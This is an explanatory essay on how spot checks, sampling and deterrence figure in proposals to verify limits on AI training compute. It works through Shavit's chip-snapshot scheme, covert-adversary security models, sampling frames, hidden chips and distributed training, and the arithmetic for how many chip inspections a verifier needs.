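# Spot checks and deterrence in proposals to verify AI training compute

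## What spot checks are for and why deterrence enters

A spot check is an inspection of a few randomly chosen items instead of all of them. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed that governments use spot checks to find out whether a company or rival state is keeping to agreed limits on training large AI models. An inspector would examine some of the chips, recompute parts of a training run, or read some of the records that a data centre keeps. Most items would go unexamined, so a cheater would sometimes escape detection. The researchers accept this because they assume that the risk of being caught would deter cheating.

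### Training runs and the rules on them

The models are neural networks, which consist mainly of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's output for any input. Training is the search for good weights. A developer starts with random weights, runs a batch of data through the network, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this with new batches thousands or millions of times. A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so the developer splits them into shards stored on many chips, which compute each adjustment together. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes monitoring training through the chips that do it, describes runs that occupy hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

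The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) Shavit puts the training compute of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. He puts the speed of an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so ten of them could train GPT-3 in a year. He projects that a model with a trillion weights would take 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would require about 4,000 H100s for a year. Both chip counts assume that the chips never idle.

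Rules on training look enforceable because training takes so many chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider only activity that uses thousands of high-end chips over several months, and they note that the leading developers were already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. Operations of that size are hard to hide, and rules aimed at them need not cover consumer hardware. But an observer can learn little from the chips alone because, as Shavit points out, training a model for a criminal purpose takes the same hardware as training one for a benign purpose, and the two differ at most in code and data.

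A rule could require developers to report training runs above some threshold, ban certain runs, or make developers wait for approval. Shavit lists several properties that a monitor could establish: the total training compute, the contents of the training data (such as whether they include code for cyberattacks), the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning, and the finished model's scores on agreed tests. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, lists two measures among the things that inspectors can verify now or will be able to verify soon: the amount of compute and how it is divided between training and inference (running a finished model to answer queries).

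Researchers disagree about whether such totals are enough. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designs a monitoring system for use between rival states, which could be installed in existing data centres. Cankaya expects coarse totals to fail against a state that cheats in secret, and asks for evidence that identifies every workload, which makes the number of things to check enormous.

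### Prover and verifier

The literature takes the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party whose computing is checked, either a company or a state that answers for its companies. The verifier is the party that checks it, which may be a regulator, a rival state or an international body. Shavit considers both domestic and international oversight. Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which each side is a government acting together with all its domestic firms. The prover may then be hiding a violation, and the verifier may be trying to steal the prover's secrets.

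According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier needs assurance that the prover's declared computing complies with the rules, and that the prover has no undeclared large-scale computing. There is already a literature on fingerprinting for the second purpose. For instance, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures a computing cluster's network traffic as raw evidence of what ran there. Spot checks can serve either purpose, depending on what the inspector samples from.

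### Why not check everything

Repeating an entire training run is the obvious way to verify it, but Shavit calls this unworkable. The verifier would have to repeat every step from the prover's record of the data, settings and starting weights, then compare the results. This would take as much compute as the original run, for every run. It would also expose the training data, settings and weights, which companies guard as trade secrets and a rival government might want.

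There is a technical obstacle too. Because of noise at the hardware level, two repetitions of the same sequence of updates drift gradually apart, so even an honest run would not match its own repetition exactly. And a determined prover may be able to construct a false record that leads to the right weights. (That last trouble afflicts partial checks as well.)

Recomputing short stretches of a training run avoids much of the computing needed to repeat the whole run, and most of the drift. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) built a system for scientists to check each other's training runs. They note that a few steps recomputed from a recorded starting point come out the same apart from small rounding differences. Their verifier also trains a full reference model, which is the main reason the whole procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as one retraining. Recomputing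 the randomly chosen segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. The networks had only 100,000 to 500,000 weights, so that time doesn't carry over to a frontier model, but it is encouraging that recomputing segments took so much less computing than training the reference model.

Cost matters politically because a prover has to agree to the regime. Shavit writes that a 1% overhead on training compute would be much easier to accept than a 20% overhead. Cankaya guesses that acceptance depends on the added equipment costing less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Sampling helps less with secrecy than with cost, since a single segment can contain valuable weights or data. Shavit and Cankaya therefore both want the checking done inside sealed facilities that release only an agreed result.

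### What a hundred checks can catch

Suppose a prover's activity leaves 1,000 items that a verifier could check, such as chips, stretches of training or logged records. The prover has broken a rule, and 10 of the items would reveal the violation if checked. The verifier picks 100 items at random, so every item is equally likely to be chosen and the prover cannot predict which ones will be.

Each revealing item has a 90% chance of staying out of the sample. The cheater escapes only if all ten stay out, which has a probability of about 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. (The exact figure is 0.347, because the verifier never draws the same item twice.) So the verifier catches the violation about 65% of the time while leaving 900 items unchecked.

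*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI services that run on somebody else's computers, gives the same 65% chance of detection for the reverse case, in which 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation are bad and only 10 are checked. The chance is the same because detection in both cases depends on whether a set of 100 items and a set of 10 overlap.

A violation is harder to hide when it is spread over more items. If only one item were revealing, 100 checks would miss it nine times in ten, but if 100 items were revealing, the same checks would miss them all less than once in 50,000 attempts. Large training runs are inherently spread over many chips and many weeks. Shavit's plan takes advantage of this because inspectors need to find only one chip from each forbidden run.

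All this assumes that the list is complete, that the draw is unpredictable and that checking a revealing item always exposes it. Even then, a 35% chance of escape is large. To push it below one in a million, the verifier in the example would have to check 746 of the 1,000 items, which would eliminate most of the saving.

### The covert adversary

Cryptographers have traditionally wanted a cheater's chance of success to be closer to one in a million, or far lower. Their usual standard is that the chance must be "negligible", meaning that as the system's security setting (the length of its keys, for example) increases, the chance eventually shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of that setting. In practice, the chance is so small that people ignore it.

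*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) proposed a weaker standard for secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a joint result from private inputs without revealing them to one another. Researchers had mostly worked with two kinds of opponent. A semi-honest party follows the instructions but tries to learn more than it should, while a malicious party may do anything. Protection against semi-honest parties is efficient but weak, and protection against malicious parties was often too inefficient to use at the time.

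The covert adversary falls between the semi-honest and malicious types. It will break any rule if that helps, but it does not want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell thought this described much of business, finance, politics and diplomacy, where nobody can assume honesty but companies and institutions cannot risk the embarrassment of exposure.

Against such an opponent, they offer a guarantee with an adjustable strength, called the deterrence factor. This number, above 0 and at most 1, is the minimum chance that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. Detection is certain at 1, while at one half a cheater may escape detection up to half the time. The authors acknowledge that their guarantee "does not preclude successful cheating".

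One of their protocols uses a spot check. A party prepares several scrambled copies of a calculation, and its counterpart opens all but one to check them. A single bad copy goes unnoticed only if it is the one left closed. With three copies, and a second setting of the protocol also at three, the deterrence factor is one half; with both at ten, it is about nine tenths. This takes little computation, but the chance of missing a single bad copy falls only in proportion to the number of copies. Reducing that chance to one in a trillion this way would take a trillion copies, so the method is practical only under the relaxed standard.

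Shavit adopts this model of the prover for AI training, assuming that the prover may benefit from breaking a rule but will try it only if it can still appear compliant afterwards. He points to the START treaties, under which Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was observing the same limits.

Cankaya applies the covert-adversary model to rival states with the best hacking capabilities in the world, because members of an agreement would want to keep any evasion secret. He argues that an openly hostile attacker can try as often as it likes, whereas a covert one loses its cover the first time it fails to hide. The companion paper, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), states that covert adversaries comply only when detection is likely, but it doesn't specify how likely detection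 must be.

### Detecting a violation and deterring it

A cheater is deterred when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain from cheating. Cankaya gives the condition in this form and credits it to Aumann and Lindell. Their definition of the deterrence factor, however, includes only the chance of detection, not the gain from cheating or the loss from being caught. They leave that chance adjustable because a cheater may weigh the risk of exposure against the benefits. The name is slightly unfortunate because a deterrence factor of 0.65 is a detection rate, which may deter one cheater and not another.

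At the 65% odds in the example, a cloud company has a strong reason to stay honest if cutting corners would save it only a little money and being found out would lose it its customers. A government might well cheat at the same odds if it expects a secret training run to give it a decisive military lead and fears nothing worse than a diplomatic protest.

Deterrence also depends on whether a cheater who is caught keeps the gains. In the strictest version of Aumann and Lindell's definition, a cheater whom the others detect learns nothing from the attempt. They remark that bank robbery would be less risky if captured robbers could keep the money. An AI developer caught after a forbidden training run might still keep the model, since, as Shavit warns, its weights can be copied undetectably once they exist.

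Whoever designs a spot check must decide how probable detection should be, which is largely a matter of statistics and budget. They must also judge whether that probability would deter the particular prover, which requires some idea of what the prover would gain by cheating and what penalty it would face if caught. Proposals often address the first question and assume the answer to the second.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* infers a "powerful deterrent effect" from its 65% figure by assuming that one detection destroys trust for good. That assumption about the penalty may hold for a company selling a service, but it would need separate support for a state. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay that explains Cankaya's design to lay readers, argues that ten thousand clean checks a day would limit cheating to less than 0.03% of the workload, so both sides could trust the treaty. The statistics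 are sound for a random sample, but the conclusion also assumes that 0.03% of the workload is too little to be useful to a cheater. Nguyen and colleagues let the verifier choose the number of segments needed to reach a target detection rate, and Shavit's examples use a 90% chance of detection, but neither figure establishes that a prover would be deterred.

Baker and colleagues distinguish verification, which ends when the violator is found, from enforcement, which means penalising or stopping the violator. The enforcement options they list range from sanctions and export controls to cyber or physical attack, and they hope the threat of these measures would make using them unnecessary. They note the same division in nuclear non-proliferation, where the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

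A verifier setting a sampling rate first has to decide what to sample, because chips, training segments and data-centre records reveal different violations. It then has to work out how many items to check, and the calculation differs for each of the three. Because a failed check may have an innocent cause, the verifier also needs a procedure for telling errors from violations before anyone imposes a penalty. Only then is it useful to compare the probability of detection with the cheater's gain and penalty. If the cheater is a state, it is an open question whether anyone can estimate the gain and penalty well enough for the comparison to be useful.

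## Deciding what to sample from

Deciding what to sample means choosing a unit and a sampling frame. The unit is the kind of item the verifier draws and checks, such as a chip or a stretch of training, and it affects how much a failed check proves. The sampling frame is the list of all the items the verifier could draw, so it limits which violations the sample can catch.

### Chips, snapshots, segments and workloads

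The largest unit to sample is the chip. An inspector visits a data centre, reads a chip's identity and checks it against a register of chip owners and locations. In Shavit's design, the inspector can also retrieve weight snapshots that the chip's firmware (low-level software built into the device) occasionally saves. The prover must then provide the transcript of the training run that led to those weights.

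A training segment is a short stretch of a declared run that the verifier recomputes. The smallest unit is a single workload, such as one answer from a finished model. Cankaya wants records detailed enough to identify every forward pass (one trip of data through the network). A verifier could then distinguish training from inference, or confirm that only approved models ran.

| Unit | What one revealing item proves | What a check costs | What it exposes |
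|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The prover moved or hid hardware (but not what the chip computed) | A visit | The number of chips and their location |
| Weight snapshot | The chip held weights that no declared run explains | Retrieving the snapshot and checking the transcript offered for it | Very little if the snapshot is a hash, part of the model if it is a copy; the transcript needs protection either way |
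| Training segment | The transcript is false at that point, or the run used forbidden data or settings | About as much computing as the segment originally took | The weights, data and code for those steps |
| Single workload | One small piece of computing differed from the prover's account | One replay, usually cheap | A customer's query or a company's code |

Recomputing segments can't catch a run that the prover never declared, because there is no transcript to cut into segments. Snapshots can expose such a run, but they can't show whether the transcript that the prover offers for it is genuine. Shavit's proposal therefore needs snapshots to force the prover to declare its runs and recomputed segments to test those declarations.

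The choice of unit can also change the violation fraction a lot. Suppose a prover has 10,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run lasting one month of the year. If the unit is a chip with all its snapshots from the year, one item in ten is revealing, and a sample of 50 chips will include a revealing one about 99.5% of the time. If the unit is a single snapshot, from a random chip at a random moment, only one item in 120 is revealing, and a sample of 50 snapshots will include a revealing one about 34% of the time.

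A verifier that can read only a few snapshots should take them from many chips. A large run occupies the same chips for weeks, so ten snapshots from one chip in one week will mostly show the same model.

### Fixing the records before the draw

The earlier example assumed a complete list and an unpredictable draw. Its odds also hold only if neither side can steer the draw and the prover can't alter an item after learning that the verifier has picked it.

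Alteration is a real danger because the prover usually keeps the records, which are too sensitive to hand over wholesale. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which describes a scheme much like Cankaya's, deals with this through commitments. For every record, the prover calculates a hash, a short string that depends on every bit of the record and from which nobody can work back to the content. The prover signs the hash, gives it to the verifier and keeps the record. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover must enter the matching records into a secure evaluation environment. If a record no longer produces the hash that the prover handed over, somebody has changed it. (The prover should mix some random data into each record before hashing it. Otherwise the verifier could guess the contents of a short record and hash its guesses until one matched.)

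The prover needs to commit to its records before the verifier draws the sample. If the draw came first, the prover could write clean records for only the items on the verifier's list, and the detection probability in the earlier example would fall from 65% to zero. Committing first adds little work, since hashing takes little compute. Cankaya separates capturing and committing evidence, which is done for everything, from evaluating it, which is done only for the sample.

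A prover might also claim to have lost a record. If the verifier accepts the excuse and draws a replacement, the prover can use the same excuse for every incriminating record. Failure to open a commitment therefore has to count as a failed check. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that inspectors could presume that any party's refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a procedural violation.

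Rivals also have to agree on who draws the random sample. A prover that could predict the sample would put forbidden work outside it, while a verifier free to choose the sample could target the most valuable secrets and claim the choice was random.

Cryptographers have a standard remedy, which again uses commitments. Each side secretly picks a random number and gives the other side its hash. Once both have done so, they reveal the numbers, verify them against the hashes and add them. The sum determines which items to check. Neither side can adjust its number after seeing the other's, so one honest side is enough to make the result unpredictable. However, whoever reveals last already knows the sum and may refuse to reveal their number if the sum is unwelcome, so that refusal has to count as a failure too.

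A hash can't prevent the prover from swapping one chip for another. If the verifier samples chips, it must either visit so soon after the draw that the prover has no time to swap hardware, or rely on evidence already in the chip's own log, such as Shavit's snapshots.

Commitments prevent the prover from changing its records later, but they don't make those records true or supply ones it never made. Cankaya's default is to capture the evidence with network taps, so the verifier doesn't have to rely on the prover's account. But a tap on one cluster picks up nothing from an undeclared cluster in another building.

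### What is not on the list

A sample gives no information about items outside its frame, however large the sample is. Let q be the chance that a violation lies entirely outside the frame, and p the chance of detecting a violation inside it. If nothing else would expose a violation outside the frame, the overall chance of detection is (1 − q) × p.

With q at 20% and p at 90%, that is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Checking every item in the frame would raise the figure only to 80%, while halving the gap would raise it to 81% with no extra checks.

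Untracked chips are the most obvious gap. The last part of Shavit's plan, after the snapshots and transcripts, is to monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody can escape discovery by amassing a large number of chips that inspectors don't know about. The rest of the plan depends on this monitoring, because without a chip register the snapshot regime would bind only those who chose to declare their chips.

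The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a prediction, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the governments would find AI chips. It says new chips are easy to control because only a few companies can design them and only a few factories can make them. Most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and the governments would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC.

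In a supplement on covert projects, the group estimates how much AI computing power China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China, equally competently, starts diverting chips a year before the deal. Its 80% confidence range is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The median, which is not adjusted for the chance of detection, is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents (hardware with the combined power of that many H100s). The group acknowledges substantial uncertainty in these estimates, and its members had differing intuitions while writing.

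A small share of a very large stock can still be a lot of chips. Shavit's trillion-weight model would take about 4,000 H100s a year to train. A project with 1.5 million H100s, all working together without idling, would finish in about a day. But *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's calculation that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. So the same gap might be tolerable under an agreement meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, but make a ban on individual training runs above a fixed size unworkable.

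It also matters whether the percentage is a share of the world's computing power or of one country's. *Introducing Plan A* gives the untraceable share as 1.5% of existing chips and concludes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit. That doesn't follow from the group's estimate, which is a share of the world's computing power. If China owned a tenth of the world total, hidden chips equal to 1.4% of the world total would be 14% of China's own, and this is the figure a verifier inspecting China needs.

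The record of American export controls gives reason to doubt the low end of the range. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

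Tracing individual sales is slow by comparison. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. That would be roughly 335 H100s at $40,000 each, the price given in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

It may be possible to find smuggled chips. The smugglers were hiding them from American export officials, and many may now be in ordinary commercial data centres that China would declare under an agreement. But a register built from sales records would initially list many of these chips in the wrong country.

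### Small sites and distributed training

Proposals leave other gaps deliberately, exempting small users because an agreement that covered every computer would be intolerable. The most restrictive proposal Rahman (2026) found in the literature would register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*).

In Rahman's simulation, which was calibrated on published experiments, a well-funded developer could spread a large training run over many sites that each stay below that limit. This was possible at every regulatory threshold Rahman considered: 10²⁴ FLOP in a proposed treaty, 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in a California law. The hardware cost rises steeply, from under $2 million for the lowest threshold to several billion dollars for the highest, because training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. At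 the highest threshold, the resulting model would also be only about as good as one trained with a fifth of the compute in a single well-run data centre.

Nobody has done this at close to full scale. The largest successful decentralised run so far reached about 0.1% of the size of a frontier model, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which argues that pooling small chips is hopelessly uneconomic. That argument is mainly about consumer hardware, though, and Rahman's simulated developer buys data-centre chips. Rahman also describes most of the simulation's extrapolations as pessimistic about performance at larger scales. The simulation is decent evidence that the lower thresholds are vulnerable, but weaker evidence about the highest one, which is much further beyond anything developers have tried.

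Distributed training also makes a single discovery weaker evidence of a violation. A forbidden data centre is itself a violation, but Rahman warns that an inspector who finds one small site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger run.

Most of Rahman's remedies would enlarge the sampling frame. Regulators would register clusters by the amount of memory on their chips as well as by speed, since memory limits the size of the model a site can help train. They would also track chips, examine company accounts for unexplained purchases, and encourage employees to report violations. Registering smaller clusters would put more honest users on the list, which means more paperwork and more entries where a check would find nothing. The verifier would have to decide whether a smaller gap in the frame is worth the extra work.

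### A cheater can choose the gap

The 72% figure is based on the assumption that a violation's location is random. A prover that knows where the frame ends can put the violation outside it. In that case, q is close to one and the chance of detection is close to zero.

The same reasoning applies to a whole verification regime. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four checks: confirming that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, confirming that they have the required properties, accounting for all computing in known data centres, and ruling out hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A cheater may have to defeat only one of these checks. It could falsify a transcript, rig a safety test, run undeclared work in a declared data centre, or build a hidden one.

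Suppose that sampling catches 90% of violations in declared data centres, and that intelligence agencies and informants catch 30% of those in hidden ones. If one violation in five is hidden, 78% of all violations are caught. But a cheater who cares only about avoiding detection will build a hidden site and face a 30% chance of being caught. Sampling enough to catch 99% of violations in declared data centres would not deter that cheater. The money for the extra sampling would be better spent on searching for hidden sites.

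The weakest part sometimes matters less than this suggests. The least guarded route may be too slow or expensive to be worth taking, as a frontier-scale run spread across thousands of tiny sites might be. The cheater may not know which route is least guarded, particularly if that depends on the other side's spies. Some violations also involve more than one route. A government that takes chips from declared data centres to equip a secret one could be discovered at either the declared sites or the secret one.

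Some detection methods also don't need a sampling frame. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence among their six layers of verification, and each of these can help with all four tasks. An engineer can report a secret data centre that the verifier never listed. If three layers each had a 50% chance of exposing the site and failed independently, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one exposed it.

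Independence is doubtful here, however, because a state that is good at keeping its engineers loyal will probably defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. If those two always succeeded or failed together, the 87.5% would drop to 75%. The 50% is itself made up, because Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three layers as unclear. A verifier can calculate its chance of drawing a revealing chip from a register, but it has no comparable formula for the chance that somebody talks.

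## How many chips to inspect

Shavit calculates the number of chips to inspect from the size of the forbidden run, the size of the prover's stock and the detection probability the verifier wants. The calculation also depends on what an inspector can learn from a single chip.

### What an inspector finds

In Shavit's scheme, firmware on every chip briefly freezes the chip at random moments, copies the part of its memory that holds the model's weights into the prover's own storage, and computes a hash of the copy. The timing has to be random because a prover that knew when the next copy was due could swap in the weights of a permitted model just beforehand.

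The hash goes somewhere the prover can't rewrite it, such as memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to, or a central server that the verifier trusts. If it's a server, the chip signs the hash, sends it and waits for an acknowledgement before resuming work. For each snapshot, the prover must also submit a hashed training transcript, which the verifier tests separately.

When one chip in a synchronised run pauses to take a snapshot, all the others may have to wait for it. Shavit's examples use one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. At that rate, a run on 10,000 chips could pause about 1,000 times a day, so each pause has to be very short.

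The verifier then draws chips at random from the register. An inspector can visit them, or the prover can remove sensitive parts such as storage and ship the chips to a neutral site. Shavit expects security-conscious provers to prefer shipping, because it keeps inspectors out of their data centres.

The inspector first compares the chip's serial number with the one requested, which confirms that the prover hasn't secretly sold the chip. Next, the inspector extracts the snapshot hashes from the log to compare them with what the prover reported. Finally, the inspector looks for signs that somebody has tampered with the logging.

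The tampering check is the main reason to examine chips physically. Chips could report their logs remotely, and Shavit thinks that might deter most provers. But a prover with unlimited physical access to a chip can eventually defeat its security features. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. Physical inspection can therefore catch a prover that disables the log to avoid being exposed by a snapshot.

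A prover could still evade the firmware's logging by reinstalling an older version that doesn't log anything, or by waiting until just before an inspection to install the logging version. Shavit would block the first in hardware and prevent the second by making chips report their updates in advance. A harder problem is that the same chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and he knows of no straightforward way to distinguish this from training. Until there is one, some chips will have to be exempt, and the scheme can provide assurance only about the chips that the prover lets the verifier monitor.

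### Deriving Equation 1

Shavit's Equation 1 has eight symbols. The values below are for a prover with 100,000 H100s and a projected model with 280 billion weights, which he calls Chinchilla-280B.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Training compute above which the rule applies | 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| a | Computing that one chip does in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| T | Days the prover takes to do H FLOP of forbidden training | 365 |
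| C | Chips the prover owns | 100,000 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| T_m | Length of a monitoring period in days | 30 |
| p | Detection probability the verifier wants | 0.9 |
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | The unknown |

Only snapshots taken after a run passes H FLOP are incriminating, because until then the prover could have stopped and stayed within the rule. A run that goes barely past H leaves almost no time to take one, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H FLOP. In these runs, the verifier has at least H FLOP of training after the threshold in which to catch the violation.

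Doing H FLOP takes H/a chip-days, where a is the number of FLOP one chip does in a day. Doing this work in T days takes H/(aT) chips. A chip drawn at random from the prover's C chips therefore has a chance of H/(aTC) of being one of the chips used.

The chip also has to hold a snapshot. Snapshots occur independently at an average rate of f a day (a Poisson process), so the chance of getting none in T_m days is e^(−f·T_m), and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − e^(−f·T_m), or 95% for the values in the example. Shavit cautiously counts snapshots from only one monitoring period, though chips in a longer run would accumulate more.

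Multiplying the two chances gives the violation fraction:

x = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m))

If the verifier makes n draws while the run is going on, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − x)ⁿ. That has to be no more than 1 − p, so n must be at least ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − x). The run lasts for T/T_m monitoring periods. Dividing the draws among them gives Equation 1:

s ≥ ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − x) × T_m/T

Shavit assumes that the prover's chips run at full speed and never wait for one another. Real runs are less efficient and occupy more chip-days, so they would be easier to catch than the formula implies. For instance, if chips ran at only 40% of full speed, the verifier would need about 40% as many inspections.

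### Reworking the published numbers

For Chinchilla-280B, H/a is about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips running for a year. A random draw from 100,000 chips has a 0.314% chance of selecting one of these chips and a 0.298% chance of selecting one that holds a snapshot. For a 90% chance of finding at least one snapshot, the verifier needs 771 draws over the year, or about 63 in each monitoring period. Shavit's table of sample sizes gives the same figure.

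It's easy to get a different answer, because the table's caption gives T as 30 days. There, however, T seems to mean the time within which the verifier must catch the run, not how long the run lasts. Putting a 30-day run into Equation 1 gives 758 inspections a year. A 365-day run gives 771, and it also reproduces every other entry in the table if fractions are rounded up. (This is arithmetic from the formula, since Shavit doesn't print the working.)

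The difference hardly matters for a prover with 100,000 chips, but it can matter a lot for a smaller one. PaLM, a language model that Google announced in 2022, took 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If the prover has 1,000 chips, the table gives 29 inspections a year for a run of this size, whereas Equation 1 with a 30-day run gives about 10. The 30-day run would occupy 988 of the 1,000 chips, so almost any chip the verifier picked would have been used in it. A verifier doesn't know which schedule the prover will choose, so it should plan for the slow one.

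When x is small, ln(1 − x) is almost exactly −x, and the length of the run cancels out:

inspections per year ≈ 365 × ln(1/(1 − p)) × C ÷ [(H/a) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m))]

This shortcut gives 772 for Chinchilla-280B, one more than the exact formula. The verifier draws enough chips to expect 2.3 revealing ones, which leaves a 10% chance of drawing none. The number of inspections is also proportional to the prover's stock of chips. In this example the verifier inspects about 0.77% of the chips each year, and would inspect much the same percentage if the prover had a million.

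Because of the 2H condition, however, 771 inspections give a 90% chance of catching a run twice the size of Chinchilla-280B. By the same arithmetic, the chance is about 68% for a run 50% over the threshold and 21% for one 10% over. To have a 90% chance of catching a run the size of Chinchilla-280B, the verifier would have to halve H, which raises the number of inspections to 1,543. Shavit mentions this option but suspects that smaller violations may not matter much, since models improve at best logarithmically with extra compute.

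The verifier also reaches a 90% chance of detection only at about the time the run ends. Halfway through the forbidden part of a year-long run, the chance of having caught it is about 68%. This is a serious weakness if the prover can keep the finished model. Shavit proposes setting the threshold at a fraction of the real limit and sampling continuously, which again requires more inspections.

### Longer, wider and shared runs

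A prover might try to evade inspection by using fewer chips for longer. Each chip inspected would then be less likely to be one of those used, but the verifier would have more rounds of inspection. Shavit finds that these effects nearly cancel, and that the detection probability falls by less than 5% even if the run takes 100 times as long. In his most favourable case for the prover, a run that would normally occupy a fifth of its chips, the chance of detection drops only from 90% to about 87%.

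Shavit proves that spreading the same work over more chips always increases the prover's chance of being detected, as long as the logs survive until the inspection. For example, a run that needs 30,000 chip-days takes 30 days on 1,000 chips, and about 950 of those chips end up with at least one snapshot. On 10,000 chips, the run takes three days, and about 2,600 chips end up with at least one.

Collusion between chip owners is a bigger problem because it increases the number of inspections needed. Suppose ten companies own 100,000 chips each, and each company supplies a tenth of the chips for a forbidden training run like Chinchilla-280B, or about 31 chips. A verifier that makes 771 inspections at only one company has a 21% chance of catching the run. To restore the 90% chance, it has to make 771 inspections at each of the ten companies, or 7,710 in total.

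Shavit worries about this mainly in the international case, where a government could force several companies to take part. He proposes treating all the owners as one large prover and sampling from the whole world's chips. Inspectors would then check the same percentage of a much larger stock.

According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Agreements with these five companies would therefore bring most of that computing power into the pool the verifier samples from. The verifier still couldn't ignore the other 29%, because it is enough for many forbidden training runs.

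### A worldwide inspectorate

Shavit estimates how many inspections and inspectors global monitoring would need after several more years of chip production. He assumes 10 million chips, more than five times the world's stock in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run the size of Chinchilla-280B within 30 days of its completion, with 90% probability, would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. He expects an inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so this would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

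That comparison makes the scheme look feasible, and I think it broadly survives scrutiny, but the 2H condition applies here too.

 A strict guarantee at Chinchilla-280B's own size would take twice as many inspections, and therefore about 464 inspectors.

The world's stock of AI chips has grown quickly since Shavit wrote. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts it at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, more than half the 30 million that Shavit's 10 million fast chips would equal. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the stock would grow from 17.1 million to 30 million H100-equivalents in about seven months.

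The table below applies Shavit's formula to the Stanford figure. The first row uses his values for p and f and a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Each other row changes one input from the first row. The results are only arithmetic, and the 2H condition still applies.

| Case | Inspections a year | Inspectors, at 1,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| 17.1 million H100s, p = 0.9, f = 0.1 a day, H = 10²⁵ | 131,000 | 131 |
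| p = 0.5 | 39,000 | 39 |
| p = 0.99 | 261,000 | 261 |
| One snapshot per chip per day | 124,000 | 124 |
| One snapshot per chip every 100 days | 479,000 | 479 |
| Same number of chips, each three times as fast | 392,000 | 392 |
| H = 10²⁴ | 1,307,000 | 1,307 |
| H = 10²⁶ | 13,100 | 13 |

Once most chips in a month-long run hold at least one snapshot, taking snapshots more often makes little difference. Compared with one snapshot every ten days, taking ten times as many would reduce the number of inspections by only 5%, while taking a tenth as many would nearly quadruple it. Since each snapshot may delay the whole run, one every ten days is a sensible compromise.

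Faster chips increase the number of inspections needed because a training run of a given size uses fewer chips. The compute threshold has the largest effect, and raising it tenfold cuts the number of inspections by a factor of ten.

Shavit treats the 90% as the verifier's choice and doesn't derive it from a prover's gain or penalty. Reaching 99% takes twice as many inspections as 90%, and reaching 99.9% takes three times as many.

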